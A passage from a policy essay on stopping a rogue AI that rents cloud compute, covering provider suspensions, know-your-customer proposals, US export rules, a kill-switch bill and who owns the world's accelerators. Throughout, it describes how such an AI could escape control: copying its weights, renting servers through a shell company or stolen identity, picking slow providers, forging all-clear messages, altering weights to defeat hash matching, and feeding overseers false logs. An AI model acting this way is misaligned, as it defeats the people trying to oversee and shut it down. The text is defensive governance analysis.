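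The developer's attitude probably matters more than the provider's financial stake in the developer. A developer that has lost control of its AI will usually want help, so the provider has no commercial reason to refuse. The provider can also stop only the affected machines, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200's subscriptions, without cutting off the developer's paying users. The provider faces a conflict of interest when the developer insists that nothing is wrong or asks for a few more days to fix the problem quietly. It would then have to override one of its largest customers using evidence it can't easily check, and it may own shares in the developer that would lose value if the accusation turned out to be true.

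### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

A provider that suspends accounts quickly will sometimes suspend the wrong customer, but its contract limits how much it would owe for the mistake. All three providers cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and none accepts liability for lost profits. A customer that pays $50,000 a month could recover at most about $600,000, even if the outage put it out of business.

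Going to court may not restore the service either. The judge in Parler's case gave little weight to its claim that the suspension threatened its existence, partly because Parler had admitted that money could make up for much of the harm. AWS's current terms would also keep a customer in that position from recovering most of that money.

This leaves the customer with the provider's own appeals process. Google says it may suspend a project without notice in a security emergency, and that it answers appeals within two business days in most cases. A company suspended on a Friday evening might wait until Tuesday. Railway got its access back within minutes, but it had an account manager to call.

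Low liability makes it easier for providers to stop a suspected AI before they have proof, but when they are wrong, slow appeals leave small customers with most of the harm. A provider could reduce that harm by having someone review emergency suspensions within an hour, including at weekends. Reviewers would also need a reliable way to reach the customer. When Google suspends a project, it sends the notice to the email address the owner used to create it. If an AI controlled that mailbox, it could write the appeal in its developer's name, so the reviewer should phone someone the developer had named in advance.

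## What can customer identity checks reveal and revoke?

A provider can phone a suspended customer only if it knows who the customer is. In 2023, US law did not require cloud providers to verify customers' identities before renting out advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a requirement, modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that make banks establish who their clients are. The US government has since applied parts of the idea, mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. None of these rules would stop an AI from renting a few servers under an American name.

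### The banking model

US banks have to identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, watch for unusual activity and report suspicious cases to the Treasury. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to do the same for customers that use enough compute to train a leading model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the strongest models of 2023, and adjusting it as training methods improve.

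A provider can calculate how many operations a customer has run without looking at the customer's files, by multiplying the chip-hours it bills by the speed of the chip. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold for identity checks. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and each owner's date of birth, home address and government identity number, and compare them with official registers. US financial rules define an owner as any individual who holds at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. An AI that secretly ran a company would have substantial control but would not be an individual, so the form would show only the human director.

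Providers would also ask what the compute is for and report customers that fit a high-risk profile to the government. One warning sign on Egan and Heim's list is money from an unclear source, and a customer that didn't explain the source could lose access. An AI paying with cryptocurrency might have more trouble explaining where its money came from than providing documents.

The government could also order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the rules. Providers can already suspend most suspicious accounts under their contracts, so this power would matter mainly when a provider was reluctant. Egan and Heim prefer controlling cloud access to controlling chip sales because a provider can shut off rented compute at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

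Banking also shows how such rules fail. US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but many didn't until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers also split their payments into smaller ones to avoid the reports, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try structuring too, by dividing a large project among several accounts or providers.

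AI systems as customers come up only in a footnote, about a hypothetical model seeking more compute to copy itself. The proposed answer is to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An AI would then need a company or a person to sign for it, which is harder to get than an email address but far from impossible.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's possible duties into four roles. A securer protects customers' models from theft, which also makes it harder for an AI to copy its own weights to another provider. A record keeper stores who rented which chips and when, so that investigators can trace an incident. A verifier checks who customers are and whether their work complies with the law. An enforcer restricts or ends customers' access.

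Providers already hold much of the information these roles require, because they need it to bill customers and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job has used and to distinguish training a large model from large-scale inference. Finding out more, such as whether a model has passed a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data. Some providers sell confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that even the provider can't read it.

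These methods are much better at finding a large training run than a small rogue AI. An AI running one copy of itself does inference on a few servers, renting the same chips for the same hours as a small company with an open-weight model. Egan and Heim suggest studying network traffic as a further clue. An agent working for itself might send many requests and receive few, unlike a chatbot with thousands of users, but traffic from companies that run agents for their own staff would look much the same.

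Identity records become more useful once someone has found one of the AI's accounts. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has escaped and traces a payment to a rented server. If the provider has verified the payer's name, it can look for other accounts with the same owner and suspend them together. If it has only an email address, it may be unable to link that account to others the AI has opened.

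Egan and Heim suggest connecting accounts at different companies through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Providers may need new legislation first, because US antitrust law can restrict what competitors tell each other.

The four roles are awkward to apply when a developer owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the duties by calling its own use internal. But the company would then be checking itself, so an outside regulator would have to look at its records.

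### US rules from 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. The department published a draft rule covering both requirements in January 2024.

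The draft seems never to have become a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, though the 2021 order did not depend on it. Even if finalized, the rule would have made providers collect identity details only from foreign customers. Providers would have had to decide who was foreign, and a customer with a US company, address and bank card would have looked American.

Export law did not fill the gap. The Commerce Department's export office decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an H100 chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

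The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to let the department control a foreign person's use of a restricted chip over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It has not become law, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation on 4 December. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the House will have to vote again.

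The department has meanwhile made some chip export decisions depend on identity checks. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule on exports to China requires a buyer's KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. This makes the buyer responsible for checking its own users, with no American inspector nearby.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed part of the rental gap with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

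The rule covers anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the duty by not asking. The Bureau decides each application individually.

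Data centres, foundries and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. This is close to the KYC duty that Egan and Heim proposed, but its only purpose is to find such owners, so a customer with none passes, whatever it does with the chips.

The rule counts compute as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

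990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Hyperstack charges $2 an hour for each of its older cards, so renting 760 would cost about $1.1 million a month. They could run 23 copies of Kimi K3, using Hyperstack's arrangement of 32 cards per copy. Newer chips have higher scores, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a looser limit for small buyers. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, it let each buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau has now formally repealed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed an export classification for model weights.

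The Bureau adds up compute across linked data centres, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's compute over several buildings. Data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the compute that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. That would make it harder to train a large model, which works best on one closely connected cluster, but would hardly affect running many separate copies of a model.

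The licence requirement also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips to serve local banks and then rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions".

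The Bureau is using the supply of chips to influence which customers cloud providers serve. A provider that keeps a customer the Bureau objects to risks losing access to new chips, so the Bureau doesn't have to switch off any account itself. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. A government could make the same threat to providers that refused to cut off a rogue AI, if it could identify the AI's account.

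Providers don't need a licence for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to suggest products and posts. The rule also requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt from that part if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

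The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because selling a chip to one is not an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### A rogue AI with an American company

Suppose an AI has copied the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3. It uses a stolen identity or a willing helper to register a company in Delaware and rent 32 H100s for $64 an hour. It pays on time and does not use the servers for attacks.

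| Measure | Whom it covers | The Delaware company |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 order and 2024 draft rule | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | Looks American |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Customers near the compute needed to train a leading model | Decades below the threshold |
| Remote Access Security Act, if passed | Foreign users of restricted chips | Looks American |
| November 2026 rule | Data centres abroad with customers from China and other listed countries | Looks American and uses 4 percent of the limit |

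The gap between running a model and training one is very large. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Thirty-two H100s at full speed would need a century to perform that many:

10^26 ÷ (32 × 990 trillion per second) ≈ 3.2 billion seconds ≈ 100 years

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme covers developing models but not the compute used to run them. It also wouldn't stop the smaller models that worry biologists and security experts. They chose a high threshold so that only a handful of companies would have to comply.

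Many of the strongest models now fall below training-compute thresholds as well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Egan and Heim had expected that better algorithms would make a lower threshold necessary, and that need seems to have arisen within three years.

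Counting all of a customer's compute would work better than counting a single training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training, because of the experiments along the way. A provider that counted every chip-hour would easily notice a company of Anthropic's size, but providers already know their biggest customers, and running a copy of the weights on someone else's servers involves no training.

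A lower threshold would subject the Delaware company to the checks, but the company might still pass. Comparing its documents with official registers would expose an invented person, but not a stolen identity with correct details or a real director working for the AI. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

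The check would still leave a trail. If the director is real, the police have someone to question, and having to sign with a passport may deter a helper. A stolen identity works until its owner or a bank notices, and the AI would need more of them to open more accounts in different names. These obstacles are unlikely to prevent the first rental, but they would probably slow an AI's spread and would help investigators reconstruct it afterwards.

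### The privacy objection

Every identity check makes a private company collect personal information that it may leak, or that a government may later want for other purposes. Heim and colleagues acknowledged the danger of misuse and government overreach, and said in 2024 that some measures then under discussion might be too broad. Egan and Heim expected a strong reaction from industry if the rules required providers to look into customers' work. They compared it to the 2016 dispute in which Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a phone.

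Egan and Heim warn that if only the United States required identity checks, the customers who value privacy most could move to providers in countries with looser rules. An AI would have the same reason to move, and some small providers already ask for little more than a means of payment.

Supporters of KYC rules respond that a high threshold would affect only a few large companies, which have already given most of this information to their banks. They also note that European data protection law is much stricter about personal data than about company data, and that providers would use the chip-hours and cluster sizes already on their bills, without opening anyone's files. Heim and colleagues add that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove facts about their work, such as which tests a model has passed, without revealing the model.

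These answers are convincing for the biggest developers, but they depend on the threshold staying high. To catch an AI renting 32 chips, providers would have to check start-ups, university groups and individuals, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. Many would be giving a cloud provider their passport details for the first time. A scheme that checked only the largest customers would avoid the privacy objection but miss a small rogue AI.

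Egan and Heim suggest a compromise that would build on the 2021 order: a light identity check for every cloud customer, and full investigation only near the training threshold. For a rogue AI, the light check is the one that matters. Banks already do something similar for everyone who opens an account, and most people accept it. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but checking cloud customers would presumably cost far less, since there are fewer of them and providers have no cash deposits to monitor.

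How much privacy customers lose also depends on who keeps the records. Heim and colleagues think providers should often hold the information and give it to the government only when existing law requires it, for example in response to a warrant. An AI can copy its weights to another data centre in about 20 minutes, so a warrant would usually come too late. The provider would have to search its own records and suspend the linked accounts first. Officials could see the names later, once a judge agreed.

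## Could all the providers act together?

A cloud provider that finds a rogue AI among its customers can suspend every account it links to the AI, but only on its own cloud. The AI may have another copy at a competitor or rent a server there the same day. Stopping it could then require several rival companies to act at almost the same time. The need for joint action has become more likely during 2026 because the leading developers now sell their models through more clouds.

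### Where the leading models run

Until April 2026, Microsoft's Azure was the only big cloud allowed to sell direct access to OpenAI's models. Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and normally gets new products first, but OpenAI can serve customers from any cloud. The models reached AWS the day after the change, according to *死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. On 21 October, OpenAI announced that the models were coming to Google Cloud too.

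Anthropic's Claude models are on the same three clouds. They became generally available on Azure in June (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*). Google Cloud offers Claude in two forms, one managed by Google and the other by Anthropic (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*).

| Developer | Large clouds that sell its models |
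|---|---|
| OpenAI | Azure; AWS since April 2026; Google Cloud, in a preview for selected businesses, since October 2026 |
| Anthropic | AWS; Google Cloud; Azure |
| Google | Google Cloud |

The list is probably incomplete. OpenAI also sells through Oracle's online marketplace (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*), although a marketplace listing doesn't show whose chips run the model. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* lists SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers. AWS and Anthropic are also bringing frontier AI to customers' own premises (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). Whether a suspension would stop a model there depends on whether the equipment keeps working when it loses contact with AWS.

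An agent that loses its Azure account could sign up for the same OpenAI model on AWS and carry on without copying any weights. OpenAI could prevent this if it could recognise the agent's requests on every cloud, but it may not see all of them. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google processes the requests made on Google Cloud and promises customers that their prompts and outputs will stay within designated boundaries. Each additional host also gives an AI or a thief another place to take the weights from.

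### The odds of stopping every copy

Suppose an AI runs one copy at each of three providers, and two of the providers suspend it. The remaining copy can send its weights out again, possibly within half an hour. If the AI can rent eight more suitable accelerators, it can run a second copy.

If only some providers act, they still set back an AI that needs to run many copies of itself. If each copy uses eight accelerators, an AI that lost 900 of its 1,000 copies would have to find 7,200 to recover, which is much harder to do unnoticed than finding eight. But the other 100 copies would keep running, and nobody would have regained control of the AI.

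To end the incident, every provider where a copy runs, or could restart, has to act in time. If there are n such providers and each acts in time with probability p, independently of the others, then:

probability that all of them act in time = pⁿ

| Providers | Chance that each acts in time | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95% |

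With ten providers, each has to be 99.5 percent reliable for there to be a 95 percent chance that all of them succeed. No provider is likely to be that reliable at something it has never done before.

In the formula, each provider gets only one chance. If the AI needs a day to find new hardware, someone can call back a provider that missed the first request. With two independent chances at 90 percent, a provider fails only 1 percent of the time, and the chance that all twenty act rises from 12 to 82 percent. An AI that moves slowly is therefore far easier to stop, even if it has many places to go. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper about cutting the electricity to such a system, limits its analysis in a footnote to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, because shutting off one site is unlikely to stop an agent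 that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Providers' decisions wouldn't really be independent either, because they would probably receive the same warning from the same developer or government, and most would believe it or doubt it together. Suppose the warning has a 95 percent chance of convincing everyone and otherwise convinces no one, and each convinced provider has a 99 percent chance of acting in time. The chance that any one provider acts is then about 94 percent, almost the same as before, but the chance that all ten act rises from 60 to 86 percent. A trusted common source of warnings would therefore help even if no provider became much better at suspending accounts.

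An AI can lower the odds that every provider acts in time by choosing where to run. If nine providers each have a 99 percent chance of acting in time and a tenth has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all ten do is only 46 percent, and an AI would prefer to run on the slow one. It could also forge an all-clear message from its developer or overload the people who handle complaints. Colgan and colleagues describe how a developer might be unwilling or unable to act, how its systems might be compromised, and how people might fail to agree in time that they had lost control. They argue that a capable AI would try to cause all of these at once, so nobody should treat the combination as an unlikely coincidence.

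### What stands in the way

Providers have no common way to recognise the same model on two clouds. A cloud that officially sells Claude knows which of its machines run Claude, but an escaped copy is just a large file on a customer's disk. The usual way to match files is to compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole content, and compare it with a list. Changing one number in the weights changes the hash, as does storing them at lower precision, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. The AI could also encrypt the file. A provider could instead question a suspicious model and compare its answers with those of the known one, but only if the customer's machine accepted questions from outside.

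Even with a good matching method, a provider would have to look at customers' files or memory, which providers have agreed to do only in narrow circumstances. Microsoft didn't look inside Unit 8200's account even after a newspaper reported what it contained. Technology is also making such inspections harder. Pogorelec reports that Google plans to offer confidential computing and zero data retention, which leaves no records of requests, for OpenAI's models. Both protect hospitals and banks, but they would also protect an AI that rented the service under a false name.

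Providers could exchange account details such as names, payment cards and network addresses instead. But under US antitrust law, competitors that agree not to serve a customer may be taking part in an illegal group boycott. It is safer for providers to share evidence and decide separately, but then they would again differ in speed and judgment, which makes pⁿ small. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging signs of cyberattacks. Congress let the act expire in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The act is also about cyberattacks, so it fits an AI that breaks into computers much better than one that pays for its servers and does no visible harm.

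A mistake harms the customer far more when all the providers act together. UniSuper recovered from Google's accidental deletion partly because it had backups with another provider, and Railway's programs on AWS kept running. If all the clouds suspended a company at once, it would have no other cloud to fall back on. Providers' standard contracts limit what they owe the customer, but those limits may not bind outsiders, such as patients of a hospital whose software went down.

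The largest developers could also lose more from a suspension than any standard contract provides for. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver that capacity. A provider that withheld capacity for long might therefore lose income and be sued.

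Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks commercial incentives work against using a kill switch even where one is easy to build. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that cutting off an AI locally is probably trivial, while doing it worldwide is almost impossible. He also thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, in which the developer generally knew where the model was running.

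No single government can reach all the providers. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) found that in October 2023 the six largest cloud companies had 101 regions, or clusters of data centres, with GPUs. These were spread across 30 countries: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 elsewhere. The count doesn't include how many chips each region had, and it is three years old, so the numbers have surely grown. A US order to Amazon could in practice reach Amazon's data centres in Europe as well, but it would have no such effect on Alibaba. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a state's rules for computers abroad are difficult to enforce and that other states may contest them.

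Many of these obstacles disappear when the developer owns the accounts and wants them stopped. It can call each provider itself, so the rivals don't have to agree on anything or share customers' secrets. It could also authorise emergency suspensions in its contracts in advance, name the people who may request them, and run a drill. This would take little time or money, and I see no good reason for a large developer not to do it. These steps wouldn't help with an account that the AI opened under another name, or if the developer denied that there was a problem.

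### How rivals took down botnets

Competing companies have worked together before to disrupt botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In October 2020, Microsoft moved against TrickBot, a botnet of more than a million machines used to steal bank logins and spread ransomware. Its partners included ESET and Symantec, which compete with it in security software, and the network companies Lumen and NTT. A US federal court allowed Microsoft to have the botnet's control servers disabled.

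| | Servers found | Servers disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Original control servers | 69 | 62 |
| Replacements the criminals tried to add | 59 | 58 |
| Total after about a week | 128 | 120 (94%) |

By Microsoft's own figures, the operation was well run, but TrickBot was infecting computers again within months, and its operators did not abandon it until early 2022.

The fight against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, needed even more companies. Every day, each infected machine generated the same list of 250 internet domain names and checked them for new instructions. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group to register or block the names in advance. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 domain endings, such as those of individual countries.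 The group had to persuade registries around the world to block them, because the creators needed only one working name to send new instructions. The group largely kept the creators from using the domains, but millions of computers stayed infected for years.

These cases show that rivals can cooperate quickly when they have a court order or an established group and, most importantly, a list of targets that everyone can check. The TrickBot partners had server addresses, and the Conficker group could calculate each day's domain names in advance. Providers looking for an AI would have no such list unless investigators had already traced its accounts.

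A 94 percent success rate would also accomplish less against an AI. When a botnet's operators lose most of their control servers, they lose contact with many of its machines, whereas each surviving copy of an AI is complete. But TrickBot's operators could replace their servers with almost any cheap computer, while an AI needs accelerators with enough memory to hold its weights. Providers could watch for new customers renting such accelerators in the days after a takedown, which would not have worked against TrickBot.

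### Who could give a common order?

A government order would remove the antitrust problem and much of the fear of liability, and it would reach every provider under that government at the same time. The closest U.S. proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It is not law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

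The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off particular users and shut the model down. They would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

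*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a duty on developers, but the bill's text is slightly broader. It covers a company that operates the AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates, even if the company didn't build the model.

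| Company | Operates the model | Offers it to others | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with $500 million in revenue from it |
| Cloud selling access to another company's model | Apparently, if it processes the requests | Yes | Probably, with $500 million in revenue from it |
| Cloud renting servers to a customer who runs the model | No | No | No |

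So the bill could apply to Microsoft or Google as sellers of OpenAI's models, but not as owners of servers running an escaped copy. Under the bill, an AI that obtains its own weights without permission counts as a loss of control, so the Secretary could issue an order. But the order would go to the developer, which has no power over a machine rented by someone else.

The bill also covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charges for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost:

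10^26 ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 28 million chip-hours

28 million × $2 ≈ $56 million

Real training runs don't reach the chip's full speed, and at half speed the cost doubles to about $112 million. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so some might fall below the threshold unless the Secretary counted the experiments that led up to the final run. The bill tells the Secretary to update the definitions every year.

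Incidents during structured testing don't count either. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the break-in at Hugging Face was disclosed, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

A company that receives an order has to notify the system's users and operators as soon as practicable, as far as it can. This duty might even help an AI escape, because an AI that controls one of those accounts would get the notice too. The notice should go out only after the machines have stopped. The duty to preserve the weights and activity records would be more useful to investigators.

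Without such a law, officials would have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The Department could also threaten a provider's supply of new chips, as it now does over Chinese customers, but that takes months to have an effect.

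Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They list the possible responses in escalating order: monitoring the AI, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, cutting the data centre's network connections and cutting its power. A court order could force an unwilling data-centre operator to comply, but getting one would take time. Cutting the network connections would mean reaching many private companies, and the AI could use any connection left open. They think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

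Somebody also has to find the machines, and the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones that could have produced it. Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased space in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments it calls consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's own verified billing account and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. An identity check would have found a genuine company that paid its bills, and the firm would have no reason to ask for a suspension until a victim traced the attacks back to it.

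## How much compute lies outside the large clouds?

The hacking firm in Colgan and colleagues' example runs its agent in leased space in a shared data centre, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google have no account to suspend. The number of other such places an AI could use depends on who owns the world's accelerators. The best public estimate of that ownership comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

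Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' reported sales and divides them among buyers using company statements, financial filings and analysts' estimates, according to its *Methodology*. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

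According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. That implies a total of about 20 million.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases only | just over 1 million | 5% |
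| CoreWeave, a specialised GPU cloud | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 16% |

The last row is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the others. Hyperstack's recipe puts one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so the 3.3 million H100-equivalents could hold about 100,000 copies. This estimate is rough because an H100-equivalent measures speed, not memory.

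The owner of a chip isn't always the company that rents it out. Microsoft gets some of its accelerators from specialised clouds and rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so either Microsoft or the specialised cloud could stop those machines. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made its estimate. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

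The five companies' share may also have stopped rising. Nvidia told investors that its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

### Specialised clouds, Chinese clouds and private machines

CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and about 520,000 three years later. It has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 hold at most about a quarter of the 3.3 million in the last row. There are at least dozens of specialised clouds, and Epoch AI thinks they may own most of the remaining chips that Nvidia has sold. Many of these clouds are part of what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies usually own. These projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

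Specialised clouds can suspend an account just as Amazon can, but there are many of them, and a small one may have nobody on duty at night to receive the request.

The 5 percent share for Chinese companies excludes chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, and that China has officially bought about 400,000 from Nvidia since 2022. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian clouds, so they are probably counted in the last row of the table, where they would make up between a tenth and half of the total. A US order would have little force over these machines, although the Chinese government could presumably issue its own.

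Some companies do not rent out their accelerators. Tesla uses its chips to develop self-driving software, and other firms buy servers to keep their data private. National laboratories also have large clusters for scientific work. Only the owners could remove an AI from these clusters.

Epoch AI's count covers data-centre chips and leaves out gaming cards. A top gaming card has about 32 GB of memory, so Kimi K3 would need at least 49 of them, while smaller models run on one. The largest project to pool home computers was Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research. Its peak speed was 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). An H100 does about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers:

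2.43 × 10^18 ÷ 990 trillion ≈ 2,450 H100s

The largest volunteer computing effort ever, which ran protein simulations, amounted to roughly 0.01% of today's AI compute. The comparison is loose because protein simulations use more precise numbers than AI does.

### Who can remove a machine from a network?

Decentralised compute networks such as Akash, Golem and Render pool machines belonging to many owners, often paying the owners in cryptocurrency. A decentralised network can still control who takes part, as Ratio1 does. Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025), in *Ratio1*, compare its operators to ride-sharing drivers, who use their own cars but have to pass a background check and can lose their place.

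Operators must prove their identity before supplying a machine to Ratio1, and they then hold a digital licence on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. Ratio1's software won't start on a machine without a valid licence, and the company can deactivate operators who don't meet its standards. It pays them in its own token, partly for staying online and partly for the jobs they run. An investigator who found an AI on a Ratio1 machine could therefore trace the machine through its licence to a person.

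These checks apply to the people who supply machines, but a rogue AI would more likely be a customer. Damian and colleagues examined rival networks and found it unclear what happens when a customer does something illegal on them. Ratio1's machines are also poorly suited to a large model. Each needs a minimum of only 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of storage, and the file for Kimi K3 would fill the disks of sixteen machines of that size.

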